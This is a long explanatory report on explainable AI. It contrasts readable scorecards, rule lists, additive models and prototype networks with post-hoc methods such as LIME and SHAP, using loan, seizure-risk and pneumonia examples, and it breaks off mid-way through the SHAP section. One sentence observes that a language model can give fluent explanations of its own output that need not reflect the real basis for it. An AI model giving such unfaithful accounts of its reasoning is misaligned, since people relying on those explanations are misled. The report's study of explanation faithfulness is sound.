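# Explainable AI and clear-box decision systems: what they deliver in practice and what they cannot guarantee

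## What does it mean to call a decision system a clear box?

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is research that tries to make the outputs of computer systems understandable to people. It matters most when those outputs are decisions about people, such as who gets a loan, which families a child-welfare office investigates, or whether a defendant gets bail. Developers can build a clear box, a model whose own steps from input to output a person can read and follow. Alternatively, they can build a black box, whose steps people cannot follow, and add a second method that produces an account of each output afterwards. Researchers, banks and regulators have disagreed for years about which approach to use, partly because they want different things from an explanation.

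### One refused loan

Suppose a bank uses software to give every loan applicant a risk score and lends only if the score is below 0.5. (The set-up comes from *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of what legal experts require of explanations.) One applicant scores 0.62, so the bank turns her down.

A rejected loan applicant wants to know what about her led to the refusal and what she would have to change. She has told the loan officer about a better-paid job that starts next month, and he needs to know whether the score already takes that into account and, if not, how far he should adjust the score. An engineer at the bank wants to rule out a fault, such as a blank field that the software read as a zero. The regulator cares less about her than about the next hundred thousand applicants, and wants to know whether the bank refuses people on lawful grounds and what the software will do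 if interest rates reach levels that do not appear in its data.

Jung and Bracke (2019), who worked at the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, a British financial regulator, sorted the questions people ask about a model into five types. A customer asks what drove one decision. A manager asks what drives the decisions in general, and how a new model differs from an older, simpler one. Managers and regulators may also ask exactly how the output changes when an input changes, and how the model will behave under new conditions. Jung and Bracke consider the last question the hardest to answer fully.

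Official definitions of explainability differ in the same way. *Managing explanations*, a Bank for International Settlements paper by Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025), found no commonly agreed definition. US agencies define it as how a system uses inputs to produce outputs, which would suit the engineer. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, asks for easy-to-understand information that lets affected people see how a system reached its result, which would suit the applicant. FCA and Bank of England staff, in the FCA's *Explaining why the computer says ‘no’*, settled for "sufficient interpretability", and what is sufficient may depend on the use and on who is asking.

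Some people do not want the mechanics at all. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Explanation and justification in partial view AI models* describes a 2022 panel at which the philosopher Boris Babic pointed out that patients take prescription drugs without knowing the biochemistry, because they trust the regulators who oversee testing. A doctor or patient using a medical AI system may likewise care mostly about validation, meaning whether somebody has tested its results on cases it was not trained on. Wanting validation is reasonable, but it would not help the refused applicant work out what to do next.

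The bank and the applicant may also have different interests. *The explanation dialogues* assumes that the bank explains itself voluntarily and truthfully, but in practice a bank has some reason to withhold information. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), the final report on the subject from the US standards body NIST, warns that many explanations put together could expose a firm's intellectual property, even if each one reveals little.

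### Models, features and training

A model, in this setting, is a rule for turning inputs into an output. Each item of input is a feature. A toy credit model with two features might look like this:

risk = 0.30 + 0.12 × (missed payments in the past two years) − 0.02 × (years in current job)

The applicant missed three payments and has held her job for two years, so her score is 0.30 + 0.36 − 0.04 = 0.62. Someone at the bank could have picked the formula's three numbers by hand, but more often a computer finds them by training. It adjusts the numbers until the scores fit past borrowers' known outcomes as closely as possible. A large neural network, a model built from many layers of simple calculations, can have billions of adjustable numbers instead of three.

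Loan records are tabular data, with a row for each person and a column for each feature, and every column has a name and a meaning before training starts. A photograph, by contrast, reaches the computer as a grid of brightness values, and no single value means "tumour" or "cat". The model has to build its own patterns from thousands of pixels, and those patterns have no labels. Text poses a similar problem because what a word contributes depends on the words around it. Clear boxes are therefore easier to build for lending than for medical scans. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) made an influential case for using clear boxes wherever the stakes are high, but she grants that interpretability is much harder to define for images.

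### Secrecy and complexity

People call a system a black box either because its owner keeps it secret or because it is too complicated for anyone to follow. Some systems are both.

Rudin's example of a secret system is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The vendor does not disclose the formula, but Rudin cites evidence that it is not complicated. By contrast, anyone can see an open neural network's input features and layout and run experiments on its parts, yet still lack a usable explanation of a particular output. Secrecy can be the worse problem for outsiders, because they may not even be able to try a secret model on test cases. Secrecy can also lead to complexity. As Rudin notes, competitors could easily reverse-engineer a very simple formula, so a firm that sells predictions has an incentive to make its formula complicated.

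*Machine learning explainability in finance* (Bracke, Datta and colleagues, 2019) used data on 6 million UK mortgages to predict defaults. In a simple model, the predicted risk plotted against the interest rate formed a straight line. In the machine-learning model, the same plot gave what Jung and Bracke call "a slightly muddled up-and-down of dots". For a rate of 10%, which lay outside the plotted data, a reader can find the simple model's prediction by extending the line with a ruler, but can find the machine-learning model's prediction only by testing it at that rate. Yet the two models mostly agreed on which features mattered, and both ranked the age of the mortgage first, so a list of the main drivers would have made them look nearly the same.

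Publishing a decision system's code removes secrecy, but does not by itself make the system's decisions understandable. The social network X, formerly Twitter, has published its code more than once. The 2023 release exposed manual filters and code that critics found tangled, but people could read the rules. Gregor Wiedemann, a researcher quoted in Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X’s Algorithm Published*, says that earlier versions directly revealed a preference for posts by the owner, Elon Musk. In January 2026, according to PPC Land's *x exposes algorithm secrets*, X published the code of a new system that had replaced the hand-written rules with a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots. Musk presented this as openness. The researchers in Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) disagreed. Wiedemann's explanation is that the preferences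 are now in the trained model rather than the code. He believes that the model now favours angry and populist posts because they attract replies. This is plausible, but reading the code cannot confirm or refute it.

X also kept part of the system secret, since the release lacked the training data and the final model. The system would have remained complex even if the company had published those too. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) argues more generally that even full access to a network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, may not reveal why it produced a given output.

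That paper treats opacity as a lasting property of the technology. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) emphasizes instead that whoever makes the decisions also chooses the algorithm, that the gain in performance from an opaque one is often small, and that opacity can help the decision-maker escape accountability. The two positions are compatible. A bank's large neural network may be too complex to explain, but the bank could have chosen a different model, and the network's complexity doesn't explain why it didn't.

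### Clear box, black box and explanation after the fact

Clear boxes are also called glass boxes, white boxes, inherently interpretable models and, in NIST's usage, self-interpretable models. They range from points-based scorecards to short lists of rules. In software engineering, "clear-box testing" and "glass-box testing" mean something different: testing a program by using its code to choose inputs that exercise each path through it. Black-box testing checks only what the program does from the outside. The two vocabularies are easy to confuse, but a program that runs a neural network could pass every clear-box test and the network would still be as hard to follow as before.

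Being a clear box is also a matter of degree. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) reserves "glass box" for systems that learn their rules from data but leave them open to inspection, at least by experts. Its example is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in Pennsylvania, which scores families from 1 to 20 for the risk of child abuse or neglect. The tool uses logistic regression, a weighted sum much like the toy formula with an extra step that turns the total into a probability, and auditors can read the weights. The paper puts systems whose rules a person wrote, such as many benefits calculators, in a separate class. Both kinds count as clear boxes here if a person can follow them. But thousands of interlocking rules, or a weighted sum with thousands of features, can be as hard to follow as a neural network.

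A post-hoc explanation is an account of a black box's output that a separate method produces afterwards. The panel at the Schwartz Reisman Institute contrasted this with a clear box. A developer who wants post-hoc explanations keeps the black box to make the predictions and fits a simpler model alongside it to explain them, whereas one who wants a clear box trains it on the data and discards the black box.

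NIST includes clear boxes in "explainable AI", but Rudin uses "explainable" only for post-hoc methods and contrasts it with "interpretable". The claim that "explainable AI is unreliable" could therefore be about the whole field or only about post-hoc methods. From here on, this report uses "explainable AI" for the whole field and refers to post-hoc methods by name.

### One decision or all of them

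A local explanation accounts for one decision, and a global explanation describes how the model behaves over all cases. The toy formula is itself a global explanation, and applying it to the applicant's numbers gives a local one: her missed payments added 0.36 to her score, and her time in the job subtracted 0.04. The formula also provides a counterfactual explanation, which states what would have had to be different for the decision to change. With one missed payment instead of three, she would have scored 0.38 and got the loan. With two, she would have scored exactly 0.50 and narrowly missed it.

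With a black box, it is risky to generalize from a local explanation to a global one. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) includes a test for this mistake. Participants see an explanation of the credit score of one applicant, Alex, and judge whether it shows that on-time payment is the most important factor for all applicants. An explanation of Alex's score alone cannot show that. In the toy formula, a missed payment adds 0.12 for every applicant, so its effect on one applicant is the same as its effect on any other. A more complex model may contain interactions, which are effects that features have only in combination. For example, a missed payment might count heavily against someone with a short credit history but hardly at all against someone with a long one. Jung and Bracke averaged thousands of individual explanations to get their general picture of the mortgage model, which is sensible,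 but an average can hide such differences.

### Faithful or merely convincing

An explanation is faithful if it matches what the model actually computes. An unfaithful explanation can still be convincing. Rudin gives the example of a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal history and does not use race directly. Because both features are correlated with race in the data, a second model could reproduce most of the predictions using only whether the person is black, but this rule would be a false account of how the original model works. Race would be a proxy here, meaning a feature that stands in for others, though the more common concern is that a feature such as postcode stands in for race. Chatbots raise a newer version of the problem, since, as Rystrøm and colleagues observe, a language model can explain its own output fluently and authoritatively with no guarantee that the explanation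 reflects the real basis for that output.

NIST's four principles keep these matters apart:

- Explanation: the system supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs or its processes. Their quality does not matter yet.
- Meaningful: the intended audience can understand the explanation.
- Explanation accuracy: the explanation correctly reflects why the system produced the output, or how it works.
- Knowledge limits: the system operates only under the conditions it was designed for, and only when it is confident enough in its output. A program for identifying birds should decline to name the species of an apple.

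Explanation accuracy does not depend on whether the decision was right. A bank could give a false reason for refusing an applicant who would have defaulted, or the true reason for refusing one who would have repaid. The second and third principles can also conflict. Phillips and colleagues discuss the weather alert "Tornado Warning: Take Action!", which almost anyone can understand but which omits the reason forecasters issued it. That suits people who need to reach a cellar, but not an engineer looking for a fault. The principles also do not include a way to score a system. In 2021, researchers were still developing measures of explanation accuracy, and NIST knew of only limited work on evaluating knowledge limits.

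Suppose the bank's model is a black box, and a separate program chooses "too many missed payments" as the reason given in the refusal letter. The system supplies a reason and the applicant understands it, so it meets the first two principles. The system fails the third if her score actually depended mainly on her postcode. It fails the fourth if the model learned only from long-term residents but still gives an ordinary-looking score to a newcomer with no credit record in the country.

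The toy formula does better on explanation accuracy, since the explanation and the model are the same thing, but it is no better on knowledge limits. For an applicant with no missed payments and forty years in the same job, it returns a risk of −0.50, which cannot be a probability of default. Anyone can check the arithmetic, but the bank's software would still approve the loan.

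## How does a clear-box model reach a decision?

The toy credit formula could return a risk of −0.50 because it put no limit on how much forty years in one job could subtract. Lenders often avoid this problem with a scorecard, which sorts each feature's values into bands and gives each band a fixed number of points. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a review of the field, recommends scorecards mostly for tasks where each feature has a clear influence on the outcome, such as credit risk.

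In this invented scorecard, more points are better, and the bank approves anyone who scores at least 60:

| Feature | Best band | Middle band | Worst band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit limit in use | under 30%: 35 points | 30 to 70%: 20 points | over 70%: 5 points |
| Missed payments in two years | none: 40 points | one: 20 points | two or more: 0 points |
| Age of oldest account | over 8 years: 25 points | 3 to 8 years: 15 points | under 3 years: 5 points |

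An applicant is using 75% of her credit limit, has missed one payment and opened her oldest account five years ago. She scores 5 + 20 + 15 = 40, so the bank refuses her.

Anyone with the table can repeat the sum and work out what would have changed the result. If she got her credit use below 30%, she would gain 30 points and pass with 70. Getting it down to 50% would leave her at 55. With no missed payments she would have exactly 60, but she would have to wait for the one she missed to drop out of the two-year window. An older account would not be enough by itself.

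These counterfactuals are exact, but only about the score. *A Step Towards Inherently Interpretable Causal Machine Learning Models for Decision Support* (Zapata Gonzalez, 2026) points out that a readable model still shows only correlations, and that changing one input while holding the others fixed can be invalid if that input affects them. For example, if the applicant closes a credit card to look more prudent, her total limit falls and the share of it she is using rises. The bank also can't tell from the table whether paying down her balance would make her more likely to repay a new loan.

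A careful reader can also find odd results in the table. Someone with five missed payments, low credit use and a nine-year-old account scores 35 + 0 + 25 = 60 and gets the loan. If the bank doesn't want this result, it can change one number or add a rule, and work out beforehand which applicants the change will affect.

The main reason for a refusal is harder to identify. Compared with a perfect score, the applicant lost 30 points on credit use, 20 on missed payments and 10 on account age, so credit use is the main reason. But if typical approved applicants get 20, 40 and 20 points on these features, she is 15 points behind them on credit use and 20 behind on missed payments, so missed payments are the main reason. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) describes the same effect in more complex credit models, where the leading factor can change with the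 comparison group even though the applicant's record and the model stay the same.

### Where the points come from

Real scorecards usually combine statistics with human judgement. Poretschkin (2026), in *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?*, builds two of them from a public dataset of 150,000 borrowers, in which default means falling more than 90 days behind. Poretschkin first removes two features that the lender should not use for ethical reasons, age and number of dependents, and then divides the remaining features into bands.

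Each band gets a weight of evidence, which is the natural logarithm of its share of all good borrowers divided by its share of all defaulters. In one trial set of bands, people with monthly incomes up to 2,692 made up 13.1% of the good borrowers and 17.6% of the defaulters, so their weight of evidence was ln(0.131/0.176) = −0.30. For incomes of 9,900 or more, it was 0.45. Logistic regression then finds a multiplier for each feature, and a final step rescales the results into points so that every 20 extra points double the odds of repayment.

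In an example scorecard from the paper, a borrower who has never been 30 to 59 days late gets 8 points. Being late once gives −13 points, and being late twice or more gives −29. Known monthly income gives between −4 points for the lowest band and 5 for the highest. A reader with no statistical training can see that payment history matters far more than income in this scorecard.

Lenders often fix the direction of each feature's effect as well. In the trial bands, 8.80% of the lowest earners defaulted, compared with 9.12% of people in the next band up. If points followed those rates, some applicants would score higher for earning less. Modellers therefore redraw the bands until the points only rise with income, and drop a feature if they can't find sensible bands for it. When software chooses the bands, it can reject any split that breaks the order. The same kind of limit on missed payments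 guarantees that another missed payment never raises a score, even if a few borrowers with six of them happened to repay.

A direction limit builds in an assumption that would be wrong for some features. For example, very low and very high heart rates are both dangerous, so a medical model that allowed risk only to rise with heart rate would miss the danger of very low rates.

Converting the results to whole numbers can also do damage. The usual approach, as *Learning Optimized Risk Scores* (Ustun and Rudin, 2016) describes it, is to fit a model with decimal coefficients and then round them. A coefficient of 0.4 becomes 0 and drops out, while 0.6 and 1.4 both become 1. This can spoil the model's calibration, the match between predicted and observed risks. The paper's method, RiskSLIM, searches directly for the best model with small whole-number points and a limited number of items. If it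 finishes the search, it certifies that no other model within those limits fits the training data better. A hospital that then gets poor results can attribute them to the limits it set or to its data, rather than to rounding.

### A seizure score in intensive care

2HELPS2B, one of the best-documented models built with RiskSLIM, estimates a hospital patient's risk of seizures. Many seizures in very ill people cause no visible convulsions, and doctors can detect them only with an electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity. Continuous recording is expensive, so hospitals need to decide who should have it and for how long.

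Struck, Ustun and colleagues (2017), in *Association of an Electroencephalography-Based Risk Score With Seizure Probability in Hospitalized Patients*, used 5,427 recordings from 4,772 patients at three US institutions. They allowed RiskSLIM at most six items, and it chose these:

- brief bursts of rhythmic activity that may be the start of a seizure: 2 points
- repeating discharges or slow waves on one side of the brain, or repeating discharges on both sides independently: 1 point
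- an earlier seizure, whether recent or long ago: 1 point
- isolated spikes or sharp waves: 1 point
- a repeating pattern faster than two cycles per second: 1 point
- extra rhythmic, sharp or fast activity on top of a repeating pattern: 1 point

A doctor adds up the points and reads the risk from a table. The table comes from one formula, risk = 1/(1 + e^(3 − score)), which gives 50% at a score of 3. A version with 21 variables and no rounding was slightly more accurate but too complex to work out at a bedside.

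In *Assessment of the Validity of the 2HELPS2B Score* (Struck, Tabaeizadeh Fesharaki and colleagues, 2020), researchers tested the score on 2,111 other patients at six centres. The table compares the predictions with the share of patients who had seizures in each group:

| Score | Predicted risk | Observed, original patients | Observed, new patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | under 5% | 3% | 4% |
| 1 | 12% | 12% | 15% |
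| 2 | 27% | 34% | 34% |
| 3 | 50% | 52% | 55% |
| 4 | 73% | 71% | 75% |
| 5 or more | 88% | 84% | 93% |

The overall calibration error was 4.0%, compared with 2.7% in the original patients and a target of less than 5%. Predicted and observed risks matched well, although the score underestimated the risk for patients with 2 points in both groups. The researchers also calculated the score from the first hour of recording alone and used it to recommend stopping after that hour if the score is 0, recording for 12 hours if it is 1, and recording for at least 24 hours if it is 2 or more. They warn that all their patients had been given an EEG because a doctor was worried, so the percentages may not hold for hospital patients in general.

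Later studies suggest that the ranking carries over to other hospitals better than the percentages do. *Predicting Seizure Risk from Routine Electroencephalographs in Medical Intensive Care Units* (Hsiao, Chang and colleagues, 2025) applied the score to short recordings in Taiwan, mostly 20 to 30 minutes long. The seizure rate was 12% at a score of 1 and rose to 100% at 4 or more, though only five recordings scored that high.

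In *Optimization of continuous EEG monitoring in the inpatient setting*, Valaparla, Sharma and colleagues (2025) report that average monitoring time for patients scoring 0 to 2 fell by 22.5% after the score was added to EEG reports at a Texas hospital system. None of those 101 patients had a seizure, although the published percentages imply that about 16 of them should have had one. The Texas patients may have been different, or the staff may have scored them differently. Being able to read the score's arithmetic doesn't show which explanation is right, so a hospital that wants to rely on the percentages has to check them against its own patients.

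Doctors did not always follow the score's advice. Patients who scored 0 had an average of 16.4 hours of EEG monitoring, though the score recommended one hour. Some had suffered cardiac arrests, and their doctors may have wanted the EEG to judge their chances of recovery, which the score was not built to predict. Because the score's items are visible, a doctor can see that they don't cover recovery and overrule the score.

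### Rule lists and decision trees

Points from one feature can make up for points lost on another, which is how someone with five missed payments could pass the invented scorecard. A rule list can prevent that. The bank could use this one instead:

1. If the applicant has missed two or more payments, refuse.
2. Otherwise, if the applicant is using under 30% of the limit, approve.
3. Otherwise, if the applicant has missed no payments and the oldest account is over 3 years old, approve.
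4. Otherwise, refuse.

The applicant with 75% credit use and one missed payment reaches the last line, so the bank refuses her again. The person with five missed payments now fails at the first line. The list also contains an interaction, because account age matters only for people who have missed no payments and use at least 30% of their limit. In the scorecard, an older account earns everyone the same number of points.

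*Interpretability and Explainability* (2020), an overview of clear-box methods, covers falling rule lists, which put the highest-risk group first so that the estimated risk falls with each line. This order suits hospitals, where staff want to find the patients in most danger quickly.

A decision tree also consists of questions answered one at a time, but both answers can lead to further questions. Software usually builds a tree by looking for the question that best separates the outcomes. A common measure is entropy, which is zero when everyone in a group has the same outcome and highest when the group is evenly split. For a group in which a share p defaulted, entropy is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

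Suppose that 20 of 100 past borrowers defaulted, which gives an entropy of 0.72. Three of the 60 who had missed no payments defaulted, as did 17 of the other 40. The entropies of these two groups are 0.29 and 0.98, and their average, weighted by group size, is 0.57. Asking about missed payments therefore reduces entropy by about 0.16. The software calculates this reduction for every other possible question, picks the question with the largest reduction, and repeats the process within each group until it reaches a limit, such as a minimum group size.

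The result is easy to check by hand if the tree is short. But the best first question does not always lead to the best tree, and if two questions are nearly tied, a few extra borrowers in the data can change the first split and everything below it. Two equally accurate trees could then give the same applicant different reasons. A small change in an applicant's data can also change a tree's answer. Under the third rule in the list, someone with no missed payments and 40% credit use gets a different answer at 35 months than at 37. Scorecards have the same problem, since going from 70% to 71% credit use takes 15 points off the score.

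### Curves instead of bands

A generalized additive model replaces the bands with curves. It has the form

g(E[y]) = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + ...

Here y is the outcome, coded as 1 if a patient dies and 0 otherwise, so its expected value E[y] is the probability of death. Each x is a feature, and each f is a curve that converts the value of that feature into an amount of risk. The baseline b is the same for everyone. The function g converts the probability to a scale on which these amounts can be added, usually the log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). If every curve is a straight line, the model is logistic regression, and if every curve is a set of steps, it is essentially a scorecard.

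*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a model that predicts whether a patient with pneumonia will die. The baseline score is about −2.2, which means a 10% risk of death. Being 86 years old adds 0.35, and a temperature above 41.5°C adds at least 1. If nothing else changes the risk, the total is at least −0.85, a probability of about 30% or more. A doctor can read each of these numbers off a graph.

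The explainable boosting machine, developed at Microsoft Research, is a popular way to learn such curves. Liyanage and Thayasivam (2025), in *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability*, describe the procedure:

1. The program takes one feature and fits a very small decision tree to the model's current errors, using that feature alone.
2. It uses the tree to make a slight correction to that feature's curve, then goes on to the next feature. It cycles through all of them many times.
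3. It looks for pairs of features with a joint effect and adds a term for each useful pair.
4. It repeats the process on different samples of the data and averages the results.

The finished model stores each curve as a table, so it no longer needs the trees. It makes a prediction by looking up one number per term and adding them together.

Neural networks can also produce curves. In *An Interpretable Deep Learning Model for General Insurance Pricing*, Laub, Pho and Wong (2025) give each feature its own small network. They can require a curve to only rise or only fall, and they penalize jagged curves. Each network has only one input, so a single graph shows everything it can do, and nobody has to follow the numbers inside it.

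Pair terms are harder to read because each needs a heat map, a grid coloured by risk, which the reader has to combine with the two features' separate curves. In the pneumonia model, risk rises with age for patients without cancer, but among patients with cancer the youngest have the highest risk. Caruana and colleagues think this reflects the difference between childhood and adult cancers. An expert could go through this model's 56 terms, 46 for single features and 10 for pairs, in an afternoon. Their second model, for hospital readmissions, has more than 4,000 terms.

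### How asthma came to lower the risk of death

In the mid-1990s, researchers in a large US project tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks made the most accurate predictions. Other methods learned readable rules, one of which was that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying.

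According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, an AAAS talk abstract, the researchers took the rule to the doctors at their next meeting. The doctors thought the pattern was probably real. They consider asthma a serious danger in pneumonia, so asthmatic patients usually went straight into hospital, and often into intensive care. The treatment worked so well that they died less often than average. Caruana (2017) adds in a set of slides that people with asthma also tend to seek care sooner.

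The rule accurately described patients who had received that care, but using it to decide who needs the care would have been dangerous, because a hospital might have sent asthmatic patients home.

The neural networks had presumably learned the same pattern from the same data. The researchers knew several ways to remove it, such as retraining without the asthma feature, but they worried that the networks might have learned other such patterns that they had no way to find. Pregnant women, for example, might also have received unusually intensive care. The researchers decided not to use the neural networks on patients and chose logistic regression instead. It had also learned to associate asthma with lower risk, but they could correct that by changing a single number.

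Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model on data from the same project, covering 14,199 patients, about 11% of whom died. The graph for asthma again showed a lower risk. They describe two possible repairs. A developer can delete the asthma term, which doesn't shift the average prediction because the model centres every term on zero. Or an expert can redraw the graph so that asthma raises the risk. The expert would have to rely on medical judgement to decide how far to raise it, because the data contain few asthmatic patients who went without the extra care, and withholding treatment to find out would be unethical.

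A direction limit could have blocked the rule from the start, but only if somebody had thought to set one for asthma. It is easier to recognize a strange result than to predict it. The graphs also turned up things that nobody had been looking for:

- Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both appeared to lower the risk. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also received earlier or more intensive care.
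- The curve for heart rate was flat between 40 and 120 beats per minute. It turned out that no patient had a recorded value in that range, because staff had entered normal heart rates as zero.
- The risk jumped at ages 67 and 86. The first jump might reflect retirement and changes in health insurance. The second might mean that doctors treat very old patients differently, or it might be an accident of the data.

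The explanations for the jumps are guesses. A curve shows exactly how the model uses age, but people have to look outside the model to learn why it jumps, as the researchers did when they asked the doctors about asthma.

### When features overlap

Deleting the asthma term may not remove the whole problem. The pneumonia data also record wheezing and chronic lung disease, which often occur with asthma, so their terms may contain some of the same effect. If two features are strongly correlated, a model can split the effect between them in many ways and make nearly the same predictions.

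Suppose that almost everyone who misses a payment also gets a warning letter. One scorecard takes off 20 points for the missed payment and ignores the letter. Another takes off 10 points for each. Both give the same total to anyone who has both or neither, but a refusal notice based on the first would list only the missed payment, while one based on the second would also list the letter. The totals differ for someone who missed a payment but never got a letter, and the data include very few such people, so there is little evidence for which total is right. Each scorecard accurately shows how it calculates its total, but its points do not measure how much each feature matters in the world.

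Some terms in the hospital readmission model overlap. One patient had been admitted 40 times in all, including 19 times in the past year, 10 in the past six months and 4 in the past three months. The model has a separate term for each count, and together the four terms add 1.11 to the patient's log odds, which roughly triples the odds of readmission. Although the terms are listed separately, a doctor would probably treat them as a single reason, which is that the patient is admitted often.

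Liyanage and Thayasivam trained an explainable boosting machine on census data to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year, and sex was the fourth most important feature. They then retrained it with settings that penalized differences in predictions between the sexes. Sex dropped to tenth place and its average contribution fell by about two thirds, but the model was almost exactly as accurate. An auditor who saw only one of the two models would get a misleading idea of how much sex matters for predicting income in these data.

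Modellers can partly correct for overlap between features. In one of Poretschkin's scorecards, the software removes any feature with a variance inflation factor above 10, meaning that the other features can account for more than 90% of its variation. This gives a shorter and more stable list of reasons, but a remaining feature may get credit that belongs to a removed one. Explainable boosting machines correct one feature at a time in small steps, which Liyanage and Thayasivam say reduces the effects of overlap. The small steps tend to divide credit among the overlapping features, but an even split is not necessarily correct.

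### Deciding by similar cases

An instance-based learning system keeps its past cases, finds the ones most similar to the new applicant and bases its decision on their outcomes instead of on points or curves. If the ten most similar borrowers all repaid, it recommends the loan. If six repaid and four did not, it can report that the evidence is mixed. At least one company sells such systems for high-stakes decisions.

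The cases themselves are the explanation. A loan officer can look at the ten records and correct a typing error in one of them, and the next prediction will use the corrected record without any retraining. The bank could not show the records so freely to the applicant, since they belong to other customers. If the records show whether earlier applicants got loans rather than whether they repaid them, the system will copy the decisions of past loan officers, including the unfair ones.

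The weak point is the word "similar". Take the applicant with 75% credit use, one missed payment and a five-year-old account, and compare her with two past borrowers:

| Borrower | Credit limit in use | Missed payments | Age of oldest account | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 1 | 12 years | repaid |
| B | 75% | 3 | 5 years | defaulted |

If the system adds up the differences, A is 5 + 0 + 7 = 12 away from her and B is 0 + 2 + 0 = 2 away. B is closer, so the system predicts default. But this gives one missed payment the same weight as one percentage point of credit use. If the developers instead count 25 percentage points of credit use, one missed payment and ten years of account age as one unit each, A is 0.2 + 0 + 0.7 = 0.9 away and B is 2 away. A is now closer, so the system predicts from the same records that she will repay.

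Developers can choose the units by testing which ones predict best, and can publish their choice. A reader can then check any single decision. Understanding the system's overall behavior is much harder because it has no list of rules to read. Poretschkin describes methods of this kind as working through the geometry of the data, whereas a decision tree has explicit rules. To find out whether the system ever rewards people for missing payments, someone would have to test many cases.

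### Prototypes for images

ProtoPNet, a neural network for classifying images, compares parts of photographs rather than whole photographs, because two pictures of the same bird can differ in almost every pixel. In *Transparency, Explainability, Intellectual Property, & Copyright*, a statement to US senators, Rudin describes how it identifies a clay-colored sparrow. The network compares parts of the bird in the photograph with prototypes, which are parts of typical clay-colored sparrows, and gives each comparison a score. It adds up the scores for each species and chooses the species with the highest total.

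The user sees pairs of image patches with a number for each pair. This is much closer to how a birdwatcher would justify an answer than a list of pixel values is. Rudin suggests that the same approach could work for medical scans. If a prototype shows a twig in the background, or a label on an X-ray, a developer can see the problem and remove the prototype.

The sum is as easy to check as a scorecard, but the scores that go into it are harder to check. The network converts each patch into a list of numbers, using its own unlabelled features, and counts two patches as similar if their lists are close. It may have matched two striped wings because of their colour or how blurred the patches are, even though a person looking at them would assume the stripes produced the match. A researcher could test this by removing the stripes from the photograph and seeing whether the score falls, which is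 the kind of experiment people run on black boxes.

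## How are black-box models explained afterwards, and can the explanations be trusted?

Most post-hoc methods explain a model without using any knowledge of what goes on inside it. They change an input, for example by removing the stripes from a photograph, and record how the output changes. They repeat this many times and condense the results into something short enough to read. Some methods also use the model's gradient, the rate at which the output changes as each input changes, and these usually need access to the model's internal numbers.

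One invented case is enough to show how the main methods work and where they differ. A bank's model predicts an applicant's risk of default, and the bank refuses anyone above 20%. An engineer runs the model on altered versions of one application and gets these results:

| | No missed payment | Missed payment |
|---|---|---|
| Low card use | 5% | 10% |
| High card use | 10% | 35% |

The applicant has high card use and a missed payment, so her risk is 35% and the bank refuses her. Either problem alone adds 5 points to the lowest risk, but the two together add 30, so the other 20 points come from the interaction. With only two features, the table is a complete explanation. A model with hundreds of features would need a table too large to print, and post-hoc methods summarize that table.

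### Fitting a simple model around one case

A surrogate is a simple model that imitates a complicated one. A local surrogate only has to imitate it for cases similar to the one that needs explaining. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced the best-known method of this kind, LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". It has five steps:

1. The developer chooses parts of the input that a person can understand, such as the words of a text, patches of an image or the named features of a loan application.
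2. The program makes altered copies of the case by switching off random parts, for example by deleting words or greying out patches.
3. It runs the black box on every copy and records the output.
4. It gives each copy a weight, which is smaller the more the copy differs from the original.
5. It fits a weighted sum to the results, using no more than a set number of parts.

The coefficients of that sum are the explanation. If f is the black box, g is the surrogate and z is an altered copy, LIME looks for the g that minimizes

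Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))², where π(z) = exp(−D(z)²/σ²)

D(z) is the distance between the copy and the original, and σ sets how far "local" extends. On a laptop in 2016, LIME used 5,000 altered copies to explain one prediction by a model of 1,000 decision trees in less than three seconds.

For the refused applicant, the points given to each feature depend on σ. If all four cells of the table have equal weight, the best-fitting sum gives each feature 15 points. It predicts risks of 0%, 15%, 15% and 30%, each off by 5 points. If a copy's weight is divided by four for each feature that differs from hers, each feature gets 21 points. As σ shrinks further, this figure approaches 25, and the surrogate becomes almost exactly right for her and for people who differ from her in one feature. But it then predicts a risk of about −15% for someone with neither problem.

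Chance also affects the result, because with many features the program can try only a small sample of the possible copies, and another sample may produce a different list of reasons. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies this sampling as a source of uncertainty that LIME users should not overlook. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a weighted sum may fit badly even close to the case, and that the chosen parts may be unable to express what the model uses. For example, if a model classifies sepia photographs as "retro", no single patch of the picture accounts for that. They suggest measuring how well the surrogate fits and showing users the result.

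### Sharing out the credit

SHAP, short for "Shapley additive explanations", borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. The features are the players, and the winnings are the difference between the model's output for this applicant and its output for a baseline, which can be one comparison case or the average of many. The share of feature j is

φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S and j) − v(S) ]

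Here d is the number of features, and the sum covers every group S of features that leaves out j. v(S) is the model's average output when the features in S have the applicant's values and all the others have values from the comparison cases. The second bracket is the amount that j adds once the features in S are in place. The first bracket is the fraction of all orderings of the features in which exactly the group S comes before j (Schwartz, Wang and Fang, 2025, *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring*). SHAP thus adds the applicant's values one at a time in every possible order and averages what each feature contributes.

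The refused applicant has two features, so there are two orders. The baseline is someone with neither problem:

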